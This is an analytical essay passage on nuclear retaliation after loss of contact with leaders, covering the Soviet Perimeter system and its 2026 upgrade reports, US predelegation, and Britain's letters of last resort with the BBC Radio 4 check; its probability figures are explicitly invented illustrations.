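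Brzezinski's calls are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that people acted as a safeguard. If Gates's second-hand account is right, a senior adviser believed the false warning and was about to press for retaliation. He waited for confirmation, which allowed time for sensor data to show that the warning was false, but he had not recognised the error himself. A simple program that rejected any warning unless both satellites and radars had detected an attack would also have got the American cases right, provided that the fault did not affect the path by which it received the sensor data.

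It is less clear that anyone would have written that program correctly. The one that engineers added after 3 June was meant to detect a single known fault, and missed it when it recurred three days later. The officers noticed things that nobody had told them to look for. The numbers on the displays followed no pattern that a missile attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. The officers could compare them by telephone.

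Petrov is the exception because, by the usual account, he rejected the warning before any other sensor had contradicted it. His case is the best evidence for relying on human judgement alone, but it also depends the most on one man's recollection. The Union of Concerned Scientists says another officer might have decided differently.

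## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after loss of command

When Petrov judged his satellite warning false in September 1983, Soviet engineers were already working on Perimeter, a system many Western writers call the Dead Hand. It would make such judgements less urgent by letting leaders wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, because the forces could still retaliate if the explosions killed the leaders or cut them off.

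*Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) distinguishes Perimeter, a set of rockets that broadcast launch orders in flight, from the Dead Hand, the wider Soviet approach to command. Under that approach, a reserve command post may order retaliation once it has lost contact with the leadership and confirmed an attack. Most writers use "Perimeter" for the whole arrangement, which explains some of the disagreement about how automatic it is.

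### The fear of decapitation

Soviet nuclear command was highly centralised. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's book on the Russian arsenal, an attack that destroyed the central command post and killed the top leaders could have prevented any retaliation. Soviet military experts assumed in all their strategic models that NATO would strike first, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

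Perimeter's origins predate Ronald Reagan's presidency. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, dates the design to the 1970s, and a Russian unit history that Podvig published puts the first proposals for a command post able to survive a direct nuclear hit between 1975 and 1980. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* says that Perimeter entered service in 1985 and connects it with a Soviet belief that Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war. Reagan may have made the existing work more urgent.

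### The automatic versions

In the designers' original plan for the command rockets, the supreme commander would activate the system at the first signs of an attack. If its command station then received no order to stop within a set time, the rockets would take off and transmit the order to retaliate. A commander who learned that the warning was false could cancel the launch, but only over a working line. If the relay between him and the station broke, the rockets would launch just as if he had died, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war. According to Podvig's book, the Soviet Union by all indications never deployed this version, because planners feared that nobody would be able to stop the sequence.

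Officials were still discussing automatic retaliation in 1985. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes Podvig's analysis of an internal Communist Party document from that year. The proposal was for a fully automated response that senior officials could switch on in advance during a crisis, and the document's author complained that it was getting too little attention. This is good evidence that the system then in service needed a person, because the author would have had no reason to complain if the military had already adopted the proposal.

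### From activation to launch

The best-known description of the sequence is in Thompson's (2009) *Wired* article, "Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine". Thompson spoke at length with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces. Blair's article and Podvig's book add details.

1. **Activation.** The leaders give permission in advance. In Podvig's account they probably do so together with the "preliminary command", which connects the links that carry launch orders but does not launch anything. Blair describes a "fail deadly" message from the General Staff, the top military headquarters, that contains part of the codes for unlocking the missiles.
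2. **Explosions.** Sensors look for the ground shock, light, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. **Contact.** If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks for a working link to the General Staff. If it finds one, and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, it shuts down, as Thompson tells it, on the assumption that someone who can order retaliation is still alive.
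4. **Handover.** If every link is dead, authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. **Relay.** Command rockets fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes.
6. **Launch.** Surviving missiles in silos can fire without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the order too.

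On 13 November 1984 the Soviet Union exercised part of this sequence. Blair reconstructed the exercise from interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated the system. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent the activating message to a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile there, which took off towards a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first they seemed to be an ordinary test.

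The exercise is strong evidence that the relay worked, but it provides little evidence about whether the sensors could recognise a nuclear attack, because nobody could stage one.

### What each condition adds

Perimeter's designers treated dead lines as one condition among several.

| Condition | What it adds | How it could hold without an enemy nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders have activated the system | In calm times, neither an explosion nor a broken line leads to a launch | Leaders respond to a false warning, or a command post sends the order by mistake |
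| Sensors detect a nuclear explosion | Excludes power cuts, jamming and broken relays | A weapon explodes by accident, or a natural event misleads the sensors |
| No link to the General Staff works | Leaves the decision with the leaders for as long as anyone can reach them | Any ordinary fault, or sabotage |
| Officers in the bunker act | Gives people a chance to notice something the designers had not foreseen | The officers follow their drill |

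In Perimeter, loss of contact mainly determines who may respond. If the General Staff still answers, the officers in the bunker have no authority to launch, however many bombs have fallen. Loss of contact adds little evidence that an attack is under way, because the explosions are far better evidence. Under the rejected timer, by contrast, silence would have been treated as both proof that the leaders were dead and the order to retaliate.

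### One accident, two conditions

The conditions protect against error only to the extent that different events cause them. A nuclear explosion near Moscow would set off the sensors and could cut the lines to the General Staff. In a crisis, the leaders might already have activated the system. If a Soviet warhead then exploded by accident at a base near the capital and cut those lines, only the officers could prevent a full retaliation, by deciding not to launch. The danger would be greatest in a crisis, when the forces might be moving warheads out of storage.

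A single bomb from a terrorist group or a third country could have the same result. The sensors could not identify whose bomb it was, and people who had lost contact with their government would have difficulty checking with it.

Some non-nuclear events could meet part of Perimeter's test for a nuclear attack. An earthquake can cut cables and shake seismometers. Conventional bombing of command posts would also do this, and would produce flashes and blast. In February 2013 an asteroid exploded near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, with the energy of several hundred kilotons of TNT, causing a bright flash, a damaging pressure wave and a ground tremor. It released no nuclear radiation, so a system that required radiation should have ignored it. None of these accounts of Perimeter specifies how many sensors, or how many kinds of sensor, must agree.

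The invented headquarters with one relay station shows how much a shared cause matters. In the crisis case with frequent faults, total silence meant an 8% chance of attack, or odds of 0.09 to 1. Suppose that the sensors report an explosion in 95% of attacks and in only 1 in 10,000 of the silences that have a harmless cause. The odds become

$$0.09\times\frac{0.95}{0.0001}=855$$

which is a probability of 99.9%. If 1 in 100 of those harmless silences comes from an event that also sets off the sensors, the odds fall to about 8.6 to 1. There is then roughly one chance in ten that the launch would be a mistake.

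Events close to two of the conditions have occurred by accident, though not at the same time as far as anyone has reported. In a book that Podvig cites, Yarynich described how the command centre of the Rocket Forces once sent a preliminary command in error. FAS's *Strategic Command and Control* reports that, as Russian equipment decayed, the central command system periodically entered a "loss of regime" state in which it could not send orders. Individual missile regiments also wrongly reported that they were in "combat mode". FAS adds that the main system could prevent an accidental launch, and that Russian officials repeatedly denied that their control was weakening.

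### Who makes the last decision

The people who worked on the Soviet system and the writers closest to them mostly say that a human makes the final decision. According to Podvig's book, the command rockets launch only on a human order from a central or reserve command post. In Thompson's account, the system gives authority to the officers in the bunker. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the end of the arms race, distinguishes a proposed fully automatic system from the one the Soviet Union built, which relied on duty officers in a deep bunker.

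Blair's 1993 article gives the machinery a larger role. It describes thousands of warheads that the system could launch "automatically", and a small team that only has to "carry out certain mechanical procedures". According to The Independent, other specialists at the time thought this unlikely but by no means impossible. Much of Blair's evidence concerns what happens after someone has sent the order, when rockets fire automatically on a radio command and missiles launch without any action by their crews. Automation at that stage removes the crews' chance to refuse, but it does not show that a machine decides whether to retaliate.

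Later writers often conflated the two. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, imagines the computer "like a spider at the centre of its web", waiting for evidence of an attack. He also points out that its sensors closely resemble those in *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film about a doomsday machine that nobody can switch off. This resemblance may have encouraged readers to assume that the Soviet machine also worked without people.

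Agreement among the better accounts is also weaker evidence than it seems. Podvig's book says its description rests on a few unclassified reports, chiefly one by Blair and two by Yarynich. Thompson also relied heavily on Yarynich, and Hoffman interviewed him. Several accounts may therefore depend on the memories of Yarynich, a retired colonel, and a few of his colleagues.

In 2006 Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'", but in September 2026 he wrote that it had been able to run in an automatic mode in the 1980s. These statements can both be true if the first is about the rockets and the second is about the reserve command posts that give them orders. Most likely, Soviet engineers could have let the system run without a person, and Soviet commanders chose not to.

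Little is known about how much freedom the officers had. ТСН's *"Мертвая рука" Путина*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the Russian exile group Dossier Center, says the operator had to assess the situation and confirm the next steps. Blair's phrase "mechanical procedures" suggests much less room for judgement. Neither account quotes the officers' written orders, which would be the best evidence.

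Podvig doubts that having an officer in the system matters much. He asks what difference it would make to wire the red light directly to the key if the officer's job is to turn the key when the light comes on. But people can depart from a drill. After the mistaken preliminary command, only one missile division followed the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the order as an error.

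Those divisions had advantages that the officers in the bunker would lack. The officers receive authority only when their lines to the General Staff are dead, so they could not call headquarters to ask whether the order made sense. They would probably feel the ground shake and know that a crisis had preceded it. An officer might refuse because he saw no point in killing millions more people, but that moral objection would not depend on his spotting a false alarm.

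### The argument that Perimeter bought time

Yarynich defended the system as protection against a hasty launch. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told Thompson. Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's Soviet sources, said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

In this reasoning, a leader has an uncertain warning and a few minutes to act. If he waits and the attack is real, he may lose his chance to retaliate. But if Perimeter can retaliate after his death, he can activate it and wait. If the radar echoes turn out to be geese, as in Thompson's example, he switches the system off. Waiting also brings better evidence, because nuclear explosions on his own territory are far easier to confirm than missile launches on another continent.

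A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Let $p$ be the probability that the attack is real and $s$ the chance that the forces can still retaliate after a delay. Let $F$ be the cost of launching on a false warning and $M$ the cost of failing to answer a real attack. Launching at once is the less costly choice only if

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{F}{(1-s)\,M}$$

Suppose the leader considers a needless nuclear war and an unanswered attack equally bad. If waiting leaves a 50% chance of retaliation, he should launch once he thinks an attack is more than 67% likely. If Perimeter raises the chance of retaliation to 95%, that threshold rises to about 95%. A leader who thought a needless war far worse would have a higher threshold in both cases, but Perimeter would still multiply the required odds of an attack by ten.

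The calculation leaves out the chance that the activated system will launch by mistake. The argument works only if that chance is smaller than the chance of a hasty launch that the system prevents. Nobody outside the Russian military can estimate either one.

The argument also depends on how Soviet leaders planned to fight. Podvig wrote in 2026 that since the early 1970s their main plan had been to absorb an attack and then retaliate, a plan that Perimeter supports. In his earlier book, he described the main option as launching on warning, before the attacking missiles arrived. If the book was right, leaders may still have expected to decide within minutes, with Perimeter as insurance in case they were too slow.

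No known crisis provides a good test. Petrov's false alarm came before Perimeter entered service. President Yeltsin waited for better information during the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, but nothing published about that morning shows that Perimeter influenced him.

#### Secrecy, sensors and obedient officers

A secret system cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. When Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. In 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation still called the system "alleged". Perimeter existed to make killing the Soviet leaders pointless, but an American planner in the 1980s who believed that killing them would prevent retaliation might have been more tempted to try.

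Yarynich's defence partly holds despite this objection. Soviet leaders could feel calmer about waiting even if Washington knew nothing, as long as they themselves knew about the system and trusted it. But secrecy removed the system's other benefit, deterring an American attack, and meant the Americans could not recognise its activation as defensive.

Trust in the sensors is a harder problem. In Reason's *Defense*, a former commander of an American missile crew called computer-controlled launch terrifying in a country "where almost nothing works as it is supposed to", but he offered no evidence about Perimeter's own equipment. The record of the American 477L system is better evidence. That system also checked for more than one effect of an explosion, yet it raised several false alarms a month. Waiting for explosions improves a leader's information only if the detectors work better than that,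 and a leader who doubts them will again feel pressure to launch while he still can.

Training officers to comply creates a dilemma that better equipment would not remove. Officers who always turn the key when the conditions are met add almost nothing to the machine's check, but if they often hesitate, retaliation is no longer assured and the leader has less reason to wait before ordering a launch. To solve this, officers would have to refuse only when the alarm was false, which would require information that the sensors and dead communication lines had not given them.

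### The American answer

The United States also feared losing its leaders and had many of the same parts as Perimeter. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System used missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. The country also built seismic and radiation sensors to detect nuclear explosions around the world. Thompson writes that the United States never joined these parts into one system for automatic retaliation because it feared accidents. The American rockets broadcast orders that crews had to carry out, whereas the Soviet rockets could fire missiles directly.

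SAC relied more on keeping a commander alive. From February 1961 until July 1990, it kept a command aircraft, known as Looking Glass, in the air at all times, with a general on board who could take over if the headquarters near Omaha was destroyed. One was aloft when SAC lost its lines in November 1961. From 1967, crews on some command aircraft could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the launch centres on the ground had been knocked out. An aircraft in flight is hard to find and hit, but the general on board, like everyone else, would have to judge what a loss of communications meant.

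His orders might also have allowed him to act on it. Blair wrote that American commanders had traditionally held authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He traced this authority from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, and presumed in 1993 that it was still in force.

Declassified White House papers support him for the early part of that period. President Eisenhower approved the policy in 1957, and commanders received detailed instructions in 1959 for cases in which an attack left no time to reach him. Notes from an October 1968 meeting show that President Johnson revised the standing instructions, which until then had provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or could not be found during an attack.

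Predelegation is consistent with the claim in *Reason* that Congress always insisted on a "man-in-the-loop", because a person still makes the decision. But the contrast with Perimeter is smaller than the phrase suggests, since both countries let subordinates retaliate after explosions and a loss of contact. The Soviet system was stricter in one respect, because leaders also had to activate it beforehand, while the American authority was always in effect. The American commander probably had more freedom to wait, and his decision did not depend on a machine fed by a sensor network.

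Current American descriptions centre on the president. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2024) lists the system's functions as detecting an attack, connecting the president with advisers, sending an authenticated presidential decision to the forces, and keeping control of the forces that survive. Britain instead gives its submarine commanders sealed letters. Some American writers have proposed an automated system closer to the Soviet one.

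### Object 1335 and the claims of 2026

Russian officials have confirmed that Perimeter exists but have said little about how it works. Sergei Karakayev, who commands the Strategic Rocket Forces, acknowledged it in 2011, according to LB.ua's *Медіа* (2026). Viktor Yesin, the forces' chief of staff in the 1990s, later told a Russian newspaper that the system was functioning and had "even been improved", according to Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. In November 2020, President Putin told military commanders that much depended on such systems' ability to keep working in combat and mentioned an "absolutely protected" command post, as quoted in Інше ТВ's *Що таке "Мертва рука" Путіна. Для чого РФ відновила ядерний проєкт «Периметр»* (2026).

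Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and the deputy head of the country's Security Council, has also used the name as a threat. In the summer of 2025 he reminded President Trump online how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to "appropriate" areas, according to Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”*.

In September 2026 the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch published *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system*, the result of a joint investigation with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center. The investigation draws on thousands of purchase orders for Object 1335, a command bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. Other records mention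 at least 24 underground chambers, rock-drilling equipment and filters against radioactive dust.

The documents are convincing evidence of a large upgrade, but they do not show that the system was ever off. Podvig rejects the word "reactivated" because the unit history shows that construction began in 1982 and that the site has been operating for some time. But Russian officers' publications do describe a new stage. The Insider cites a Colonel Andreyev, who wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation. A new command post could have entered service that year even if the rest of the system had never stopped.

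It is also unclear whether Moscow wanted foreigners to notice the tenders. Інше ТВ reports that some military analysts think the Kremlin left them public on purpose, as a signal to the United States and NATO. But Danwatch writes that Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access to the database. Carelessness by officials seems at least as likely as a deliberate signal.

Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, has made the strongest claim about automation. He helped develop the original system and worked on its upgrade from 2005 to 2010. He says the system can now work "both in automated and in automatic mode". In the automated mode, machines do much of the work and an operator confirms the final step. In the automatic mode, the system needs no further human command once the leaders have activated it. In 2026 he wrote that Object 1335 had the "technical capability to carry out an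 automatic retaliatory strike".

Khalin is well placed to know what the equipment could do when he worked on it, but he does not say which mode the Russian military uses. As a veteran of the project, he also has some interest in making it sound formidable. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta also calls Perimeter automatic, but *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (Есина, 2026) attributes the news of the upgrade to the foreign journalists and adds no official confirmation.

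Podvig is more concerned about automation earlier in the process, when officers assess the warning data and leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command. He writes in his book that if Russian satellites reported enough signs of an attack, the signal might go to the highest levels automatically, without the usual confirmation. Leaders who believed such a signal could activate the system within minutes, and the officers under the mountain could not independently tell that the warning had been false.

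## Britain's letters of last resort

Britain keeps its nuclear missiles on four submarines, one of which is always on patrol. In January 2026 a defence minister assured the House of Lords that the navy still maintained this continuous patrol, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes parliamentary debates. The submarine survives by staying hidden, and a radio transmission could reveal it. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that it would break radio silence only if it could no longer do its job, so the command system never requires a reply. The captain therefore cannot ask London why messages have stopped.

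Only the prime minister can order a launch, though in a crisis he or she may name deputies to take over. An attack that killed them all, or destroyed enough transmitters, could prevent any order from going out. Each new prime minister therefore writes letters telling the submarine captains what to do in that case. The task most recently fell to Andy Burnham, who took office on 20 July 2026 (Frayer, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*). Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) calls this task one of a new prime minister's least known but most important duties.

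*Nowy premier Zjednoczonego Królestwa i listy ostateczne*, a report on Burnham's arrival from the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, describes the routine. The Chief of the Defence Staff briefs the prime minister, including on what a single Trident missile can do. The prime minister then writes four identical letters by hand, alone, and officials put one in a safe on each submarine. They destroy the previous prime minister's letters unread. It is not clear from these accounts what happens to the old letter on a submarine already at sea.

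### Two envelopes

A captain would open two letters, the second of which is the prime minister's. The most specific account of the first comes from a government brief of the 1980s. *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a post on the pseudonymous defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, quotes the brief without a file reference. The brief says that Margaret Thatcher's instructions "cease to be operative", so officials presumably wrote it in case she lost an election.

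Under the instructions then in force, a captain was to open an envelope from the Commander-in-Chief, Fleet, if there had been indications of a nuclear attack on the United Kingdom or if all Polaris and other naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. (Polaris was the missile that British submarines carried before Trident.) The envelope set out the circumstances in which he could open the prime minister's letter. Gower described the same two stages five years before the blog appeared, which makes the quotation more credible.

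Four hours of silence therefore meant only that the captain had to make further checks. The four-hour threshold suited submarines of the time, which kept their missiles at high readiness and had to listen continuously. Today's missiles are at several days' notice to fire, and crews practise continuous reception for only part of each patrol, so the navy may well have changed the threshold.

Gower calls the checking process "most complex and exhaustive" and says it takes a considerable time. Published accounts mention naval broadcasts, other radio stations and a wait of several days, but the exact number of days, the order of the checks and the result that would count as failure remain secret.

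Gower writes that military orders travel by several paths and frequencies, at least one of which should survive a devastating attack on Britain. He adds that the system has never failed to deliver a test firing message in more than fifty years. If so, the channels must rarely all go silent without an attack. But they all end at one submarine, where a damaged aerial or a fault in the radio room might affect several at once, much as SAC's backup lines met at one relay station in 1961.

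A captain who hears nothing from London also has to consider that someone else may have taken charge. In the 1980s plans, one deputy would stay in Whitehall and another would move to the fleet's headquarters at Northwood, just outside London. Ministers could disperse around the country in what officials called PEBBLE groups, and the senior survivor would then have controlled the Polaris force. A surviving minister might need time to reach a working transmitter, so a lawful order could still arrive after a first day of silence. A surprise attack, though, would have left no time to send the groups out.

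### The Today programme

Many accounts say that the captain also listens for *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, and treats its absence as final proof that Britain has been destroyed. The claim comes from the historian Peter Hennessy. Bevins (1996) reported it in *World ends when you can't hear Naughtie*, from the preface to Hennessy's book *Muddling Through*. Hennessy wrote that tuning in to *Today* would be the "final check", and that the captain would open his orders if he heard none of its presenters for "a highly secret number of days". Hennessy does not name a source in the passage.

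Hennessy later put it more cautiously in *The Secret State*, calling the silence of *Today* over several days only "one of the very last tests". The physicist James Acton quotes the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007).

Two former submariners, Robert Forsyth and Gower, disagreed about the BBC's role in the comments below Gower's essay. Forsyth, who was second-in-command of a Polaris submarine in the Cold War, wrote that listening to the BBC was "intrinsic" to checking whether Britain was under nuclear attack. He and his captain used to joke that if *The Archers*, a long-running radio soap opera, went out as normal, Britain was not under attack. Gower replied that listening to the BBC was "anecdotally" just one factor in the Commander-in-Chief's letter, the first envelope, and that it had never been part of a captain's response to a properly authenticated order.

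Forsyth is not a fully independent witness, because he cites a later book by Hennessy in support. He was also describing a different situation, in which he and his captain had privately agreed to look for signs of an attack before obeying an order to fire. Gower considered that a breach of their orders. But Forsyth left the navy in 1981, fifteen years before *Muddling Through* was published, so if he remembers the joke correctly, officers were already thinking of the BBC as a check by then. By writing "anecdotally", Gower neither confirmed nor denied the story. He wrote that he had used only public information in his essay to avoid prison.

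*Requiem For Long Wave, As The BBC Goes Silent* (2026), published on the technology site Hackaday, calls the story "probably-apocryphal". In an earlier article, Hackaday asked how a captain would tell the end of the world from a storm, a power failure, a broken receiver or poor reception. This is a strong objection to the popular version, in which losing one programme frees the captain to use his weapons. It is much weaker against a test that he would apply only after every naval broadcast had stopped.

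A story about a false alarm is harder to believe. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* says, without giving a source, that submarines reportedly went on nuclear alert briefly in 2004, when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes. A power cut at the BBC would not have stopped the naval broadcasts, and 15 minutes is far short of the four hours in the 1980s brief. A submarine keeping radio silence would also not have reported the alert at the time.

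The navy's checks most likely included the BBC at some point, as one item among several. There is no good evidence that it was the last item, or that it could have settled the matter by itself. The quoted passage of the 1980s brief, the closest thing to an official text, does not mention the BBC.

### What a civilian broadcast can show

A submarine can listen to a public station without revealing its position or needing codes. The BBC does not use the navy's transmitters, so a fault in the military network would not silence it, and an enemy who jammed the naval broadcasts might not jam the BBC. A national station also has many transmitters, so losing one would leave most listeners unaffected. A live news programme is especially useful because its presenters discuss that morning's events, and a routine interview with a minister would show that the country still has a government.

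Hearing *Today* would therefore give a captain much stronger evidence than not hearing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a captain who has stopped receiving naval messages would hear the programme on nine mornings in ten if Britain were intact, and on one in a thousand if an attack had destroyed it. Hearing it would divide the odds of destruction by 900, while silence would multiply them by about 10. If he were so far away that he would normally hear it half the time, silence would double them.

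A submarine could be well beyond the reach of a British domestic station, because the Trident missile has a range of 12,000 kilometres and Gower says the navy encourages captains to patrol widely. Seawater also absorbs radio waves, and a signal at 198 kilohertz, Radio 4's long-wave frequency, loses more than 95% of its power with each metre of depth. The captain would therefore need an aerial floating at or very near the surface to tune in, although Hennessy pictured him doing so "deep under the waters of the North Atlantic".

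*Today* can also be off the air while the transmitters are working, either because journalists are on strike or because it is Sunday, when the programme is not broadcast. Waiting several days would avoid most of these problems, as would listening to other stations, including foreign ones. A submarine's crew might even learn from a foreign news bulletin what had happened to Britain, which they could not learn from silence alone.

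### After long wave

The BBC switched off Radio 4's long-wave service at 1 a.m. on 27 June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *BBC shuts down long wave radio service after almost a century* (2026). It was the last long-wave station in the United Kingdom. Radio 4 had used long wave only since 1978, so any Polaris captain listening for *Today* before then would have had to use another frequency. The BBC blamed ageing equipment, a shrinking audience and the cost of an upgrade, according to RadioToday's *BBC sets June date for Radio 4 long wave closedown* (2026). Hackaday adds that no spare valves were left for the main transmitter at Droitwich, in Worcestershire.

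Radio 4 continues on FM, digital radio, television and the internet, but it has lost its medium-wave and long-wave signals, which travelled furthest. WorldDAB's *Date set for the closure of BBC Radio 4 medium wave* (2024) gave 15 April 2024 as the deadline for the medium-wave closure. FM reaches only a few miles offshore, according to Campaign to Keep Longwave's *BBC now expects to close Radio 4 LW during 2026* (2025). Long wave went much further, and Wang's *Final Hours of BBC Four Droitwich Transmitting Station (198kHz)* (2026) recorded its last evening through a receiver in the Netherlands. A submarine in mid-ocean can probably no longer pick up Radio 4 directly from a British transmitter. It might still get BBC news through its satellite equipment, but that would be a much less independent check on the military's own communications.

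Long wave had never been broadcast from many sites. mediumwave.info (2026) lists three transmitters, at Droitwich in England and at Westerglen and Burghead in Scotland, all due to close on the same day. One administrative decision could therefore silence the whole service without any fault or attack.

For a while after the shutdown, the transmitter played a recorded message saying that the service had ended, so any listener who understood English would have known what had happened. A device that checked only for a signal on 198 kilohertz would have found one, while one that checked for *Today* would have reported the programme missing.

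The closure would matter only if the navy still relied on long wave, and there is some evidence that it did not. In September 2025 a minister was asked whether the government would pay to keep long wave going and replied that its future was "wholly a matter for the BBC", according to Parallel Parliament's *Radio Frequencies* (2025). A motion by MPs to save the service, published by UK Parliament, mentions emergencies and remote areas but not submarines. Neither is strong evidence, since the minister might not have known about a secret naval check and would have been unlikely to disclose one. The long notice is more reassuring, because the BBC first said in 2022 that it expected to close the service, which gave the navy four years to amend its instructions.

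If listening for Radio 4 was still one of the checks when long wave closed in June 2026, the captain has lost a good way of learning that Britain has survived. An outdated instruction in the sealed envelope would be worse, because the test would now fail every day and could wrongly suggest that Britain had been destroyed. Portal Obronny still described Radio 4 as a possible check in July 2026, weeks after the closure.

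### Time to find out

Britain planned differently for its bombers and submarines because the submarines were more likely to survive an attack. In the 1960s the RAF estimated that its nuclear bombers would need 90 seconds to get airborne and 3 minutes to get clear of their airfields before a weapon exploded overhead. The bombers could not stay airborne for long. The 1980s brief therefore gave the head of RAF Strike Command standing authority to order retaliation if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not reach anyone with political authority. These conditions resemble those of Perimeter. According to the brief, the head of the fleet did not need the same authority because the Polaris submarines were invulnerable.

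A captain who waits three days still has his missiles, and an enemy who knows this has just as much reason to fear them. Firing early would gain the captain little and could be a catastrophic mistake, since nobody can redirect or destroy a Trident missile after launch. Gower says that officials would give the prime minister similar advice before an ordinary launch, which is to hold back the order until the last safe moment if in doubt.

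Waiting also improves the evidence, because most faults end, while a destroyed government stays silent. Suppose that after four hours of silence, a fault is still 1,000 times as likely as an attack to be the cause, that engineers fix half of the remaining faults every six hours, and that no message ever comes after an attack. The middle column of the table shows how the probability of an attack rises if the silence continues. The right-hand column shows the probability if one fault in 100 is permanent, such as a broken receiver that the crew cannot repair. All the figures are invented.

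| Further silence | Probability of attack if every fault can be mended | Probability of attack if 1 fault in 100 is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 3 days | 80% | 9% |
| 5 days | 99.9% | 9% |

With permanent faults included, the probability stops rising at about 9%, however long the captain waits. More time with the same dead receiver will not help him. He needs a different kind of check, such as another aerial, a foreign station or a look at the coast. This is a good reason for having many steps in the process as well as a long wait. (How to calculate what a delay is worth belongs to the general question of when to automate an irreversible decision.)

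Waiting has some drawbacks. The crew will eventually run out of food, an enemy may be hunting the submarine, and surviving allies may want its help. But these problems build up over days or weeks, whereas the bomber commanders had only minutes.

### Orders for an unknown war

When the captain finally opens the prime minister's letter, it may not settle much. Acton quotes Hennessy's list of four possible instructions, which came from a "veteran nuclear planner":

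- put the submarine under American command, if the United States is still there;
- sail to Australia, if it is still there;
- retaliate, which in the planner's words meant "take out Moscow";
- use your own judgement.

Other versions differ slightly. Forces News and Portal Obronny both include an explicit order not to retaliate, which Hennessy's list only implies.

The government has not confirmed any of these options. In July 2026 the Ministry of Defence told the journalist Tom Pashby that it held no information on the options and that nobody keeps the letters once new ones replace them (Pashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). Pashby had asked the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters, for documents showing whether the options include the four on a similar published list. In August 2026 it said that it held this information but would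 withhold it on national security grounds (Pashby, 2026, *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders*). The reply confirms that relevant documents exist, but not that the list is right.

Former prime ministers have given few reliable clues. James Callaghan, prime minister in the 1970s, said that if he had felt it necessary to use the weapons, "then I would have done it". Forces News also says that John Major, Tony Blair and Gordon Brown each told the BBC that they had ruled out using the weapons against civilian targets. That claim needs better evidence, because Forces News quotes none of them and Gower writes that only the serving prime minister knows what the letter says.

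Gower argues that the letter deters an enemy whatever it says, because the enemy cannot rule out an order to retaliate. A prime minister who thinks retaliation would be pointless slaughter can therefore forbid it without weakening the deterrent, as long as the order stays secret. By the time a captain reads the letter, deterrence has already failed, so the order needs some other justification.

The prime minister has to write the letter without knowing who will attack, whether the attack will be deliberate, or whether Britain's allies will still be fighting or will have made peace. The captain may know little more. Silence from London does not identify an attacker, and an order to retaliate is of little use to a captain who does not know who attacked. The missiles have had no preset targets since 1994, although the submarine carries the information needed to fire at a wide range of possible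 enemies.

The captain can also physically launch his missiles without a code from outside. British missiles have no permissive action links, the locks that would require one, because a captain acting on the letter would have nobody left to send it. The main protection against an unauthorised launch is that he and his crew follow the procedures. They might also break procedure by not launching when told to. Acton had heard senior naval figures suggest that a captain might use his own judgement even if the letter told him to retaliate.

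Leaving the decision to the captain is the hardest of the four options to defend. It is a form of predelegation, and the captain would have none of the political advice that normally accompanies a launch decision. In his argument with Forsyth, Gower said that a captain on distant patrol cannot have the facts needed to judge whether a launch is necessary or lawful. He concluded that a captain should obey an authenticated order and leave the responsibility with the prime minister and the government's lawyers. Forsyth thought that the law still held the captain responsible, and that a captain could not make a moral choice without knowing the facts. If Gower is right about how little a captain can know, a letter with the instruction "use your own judgement" gives the decision to someone who lacks the facts to make it.

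## The 2010 missile outage and the ambiguity of satellite and cyber failures
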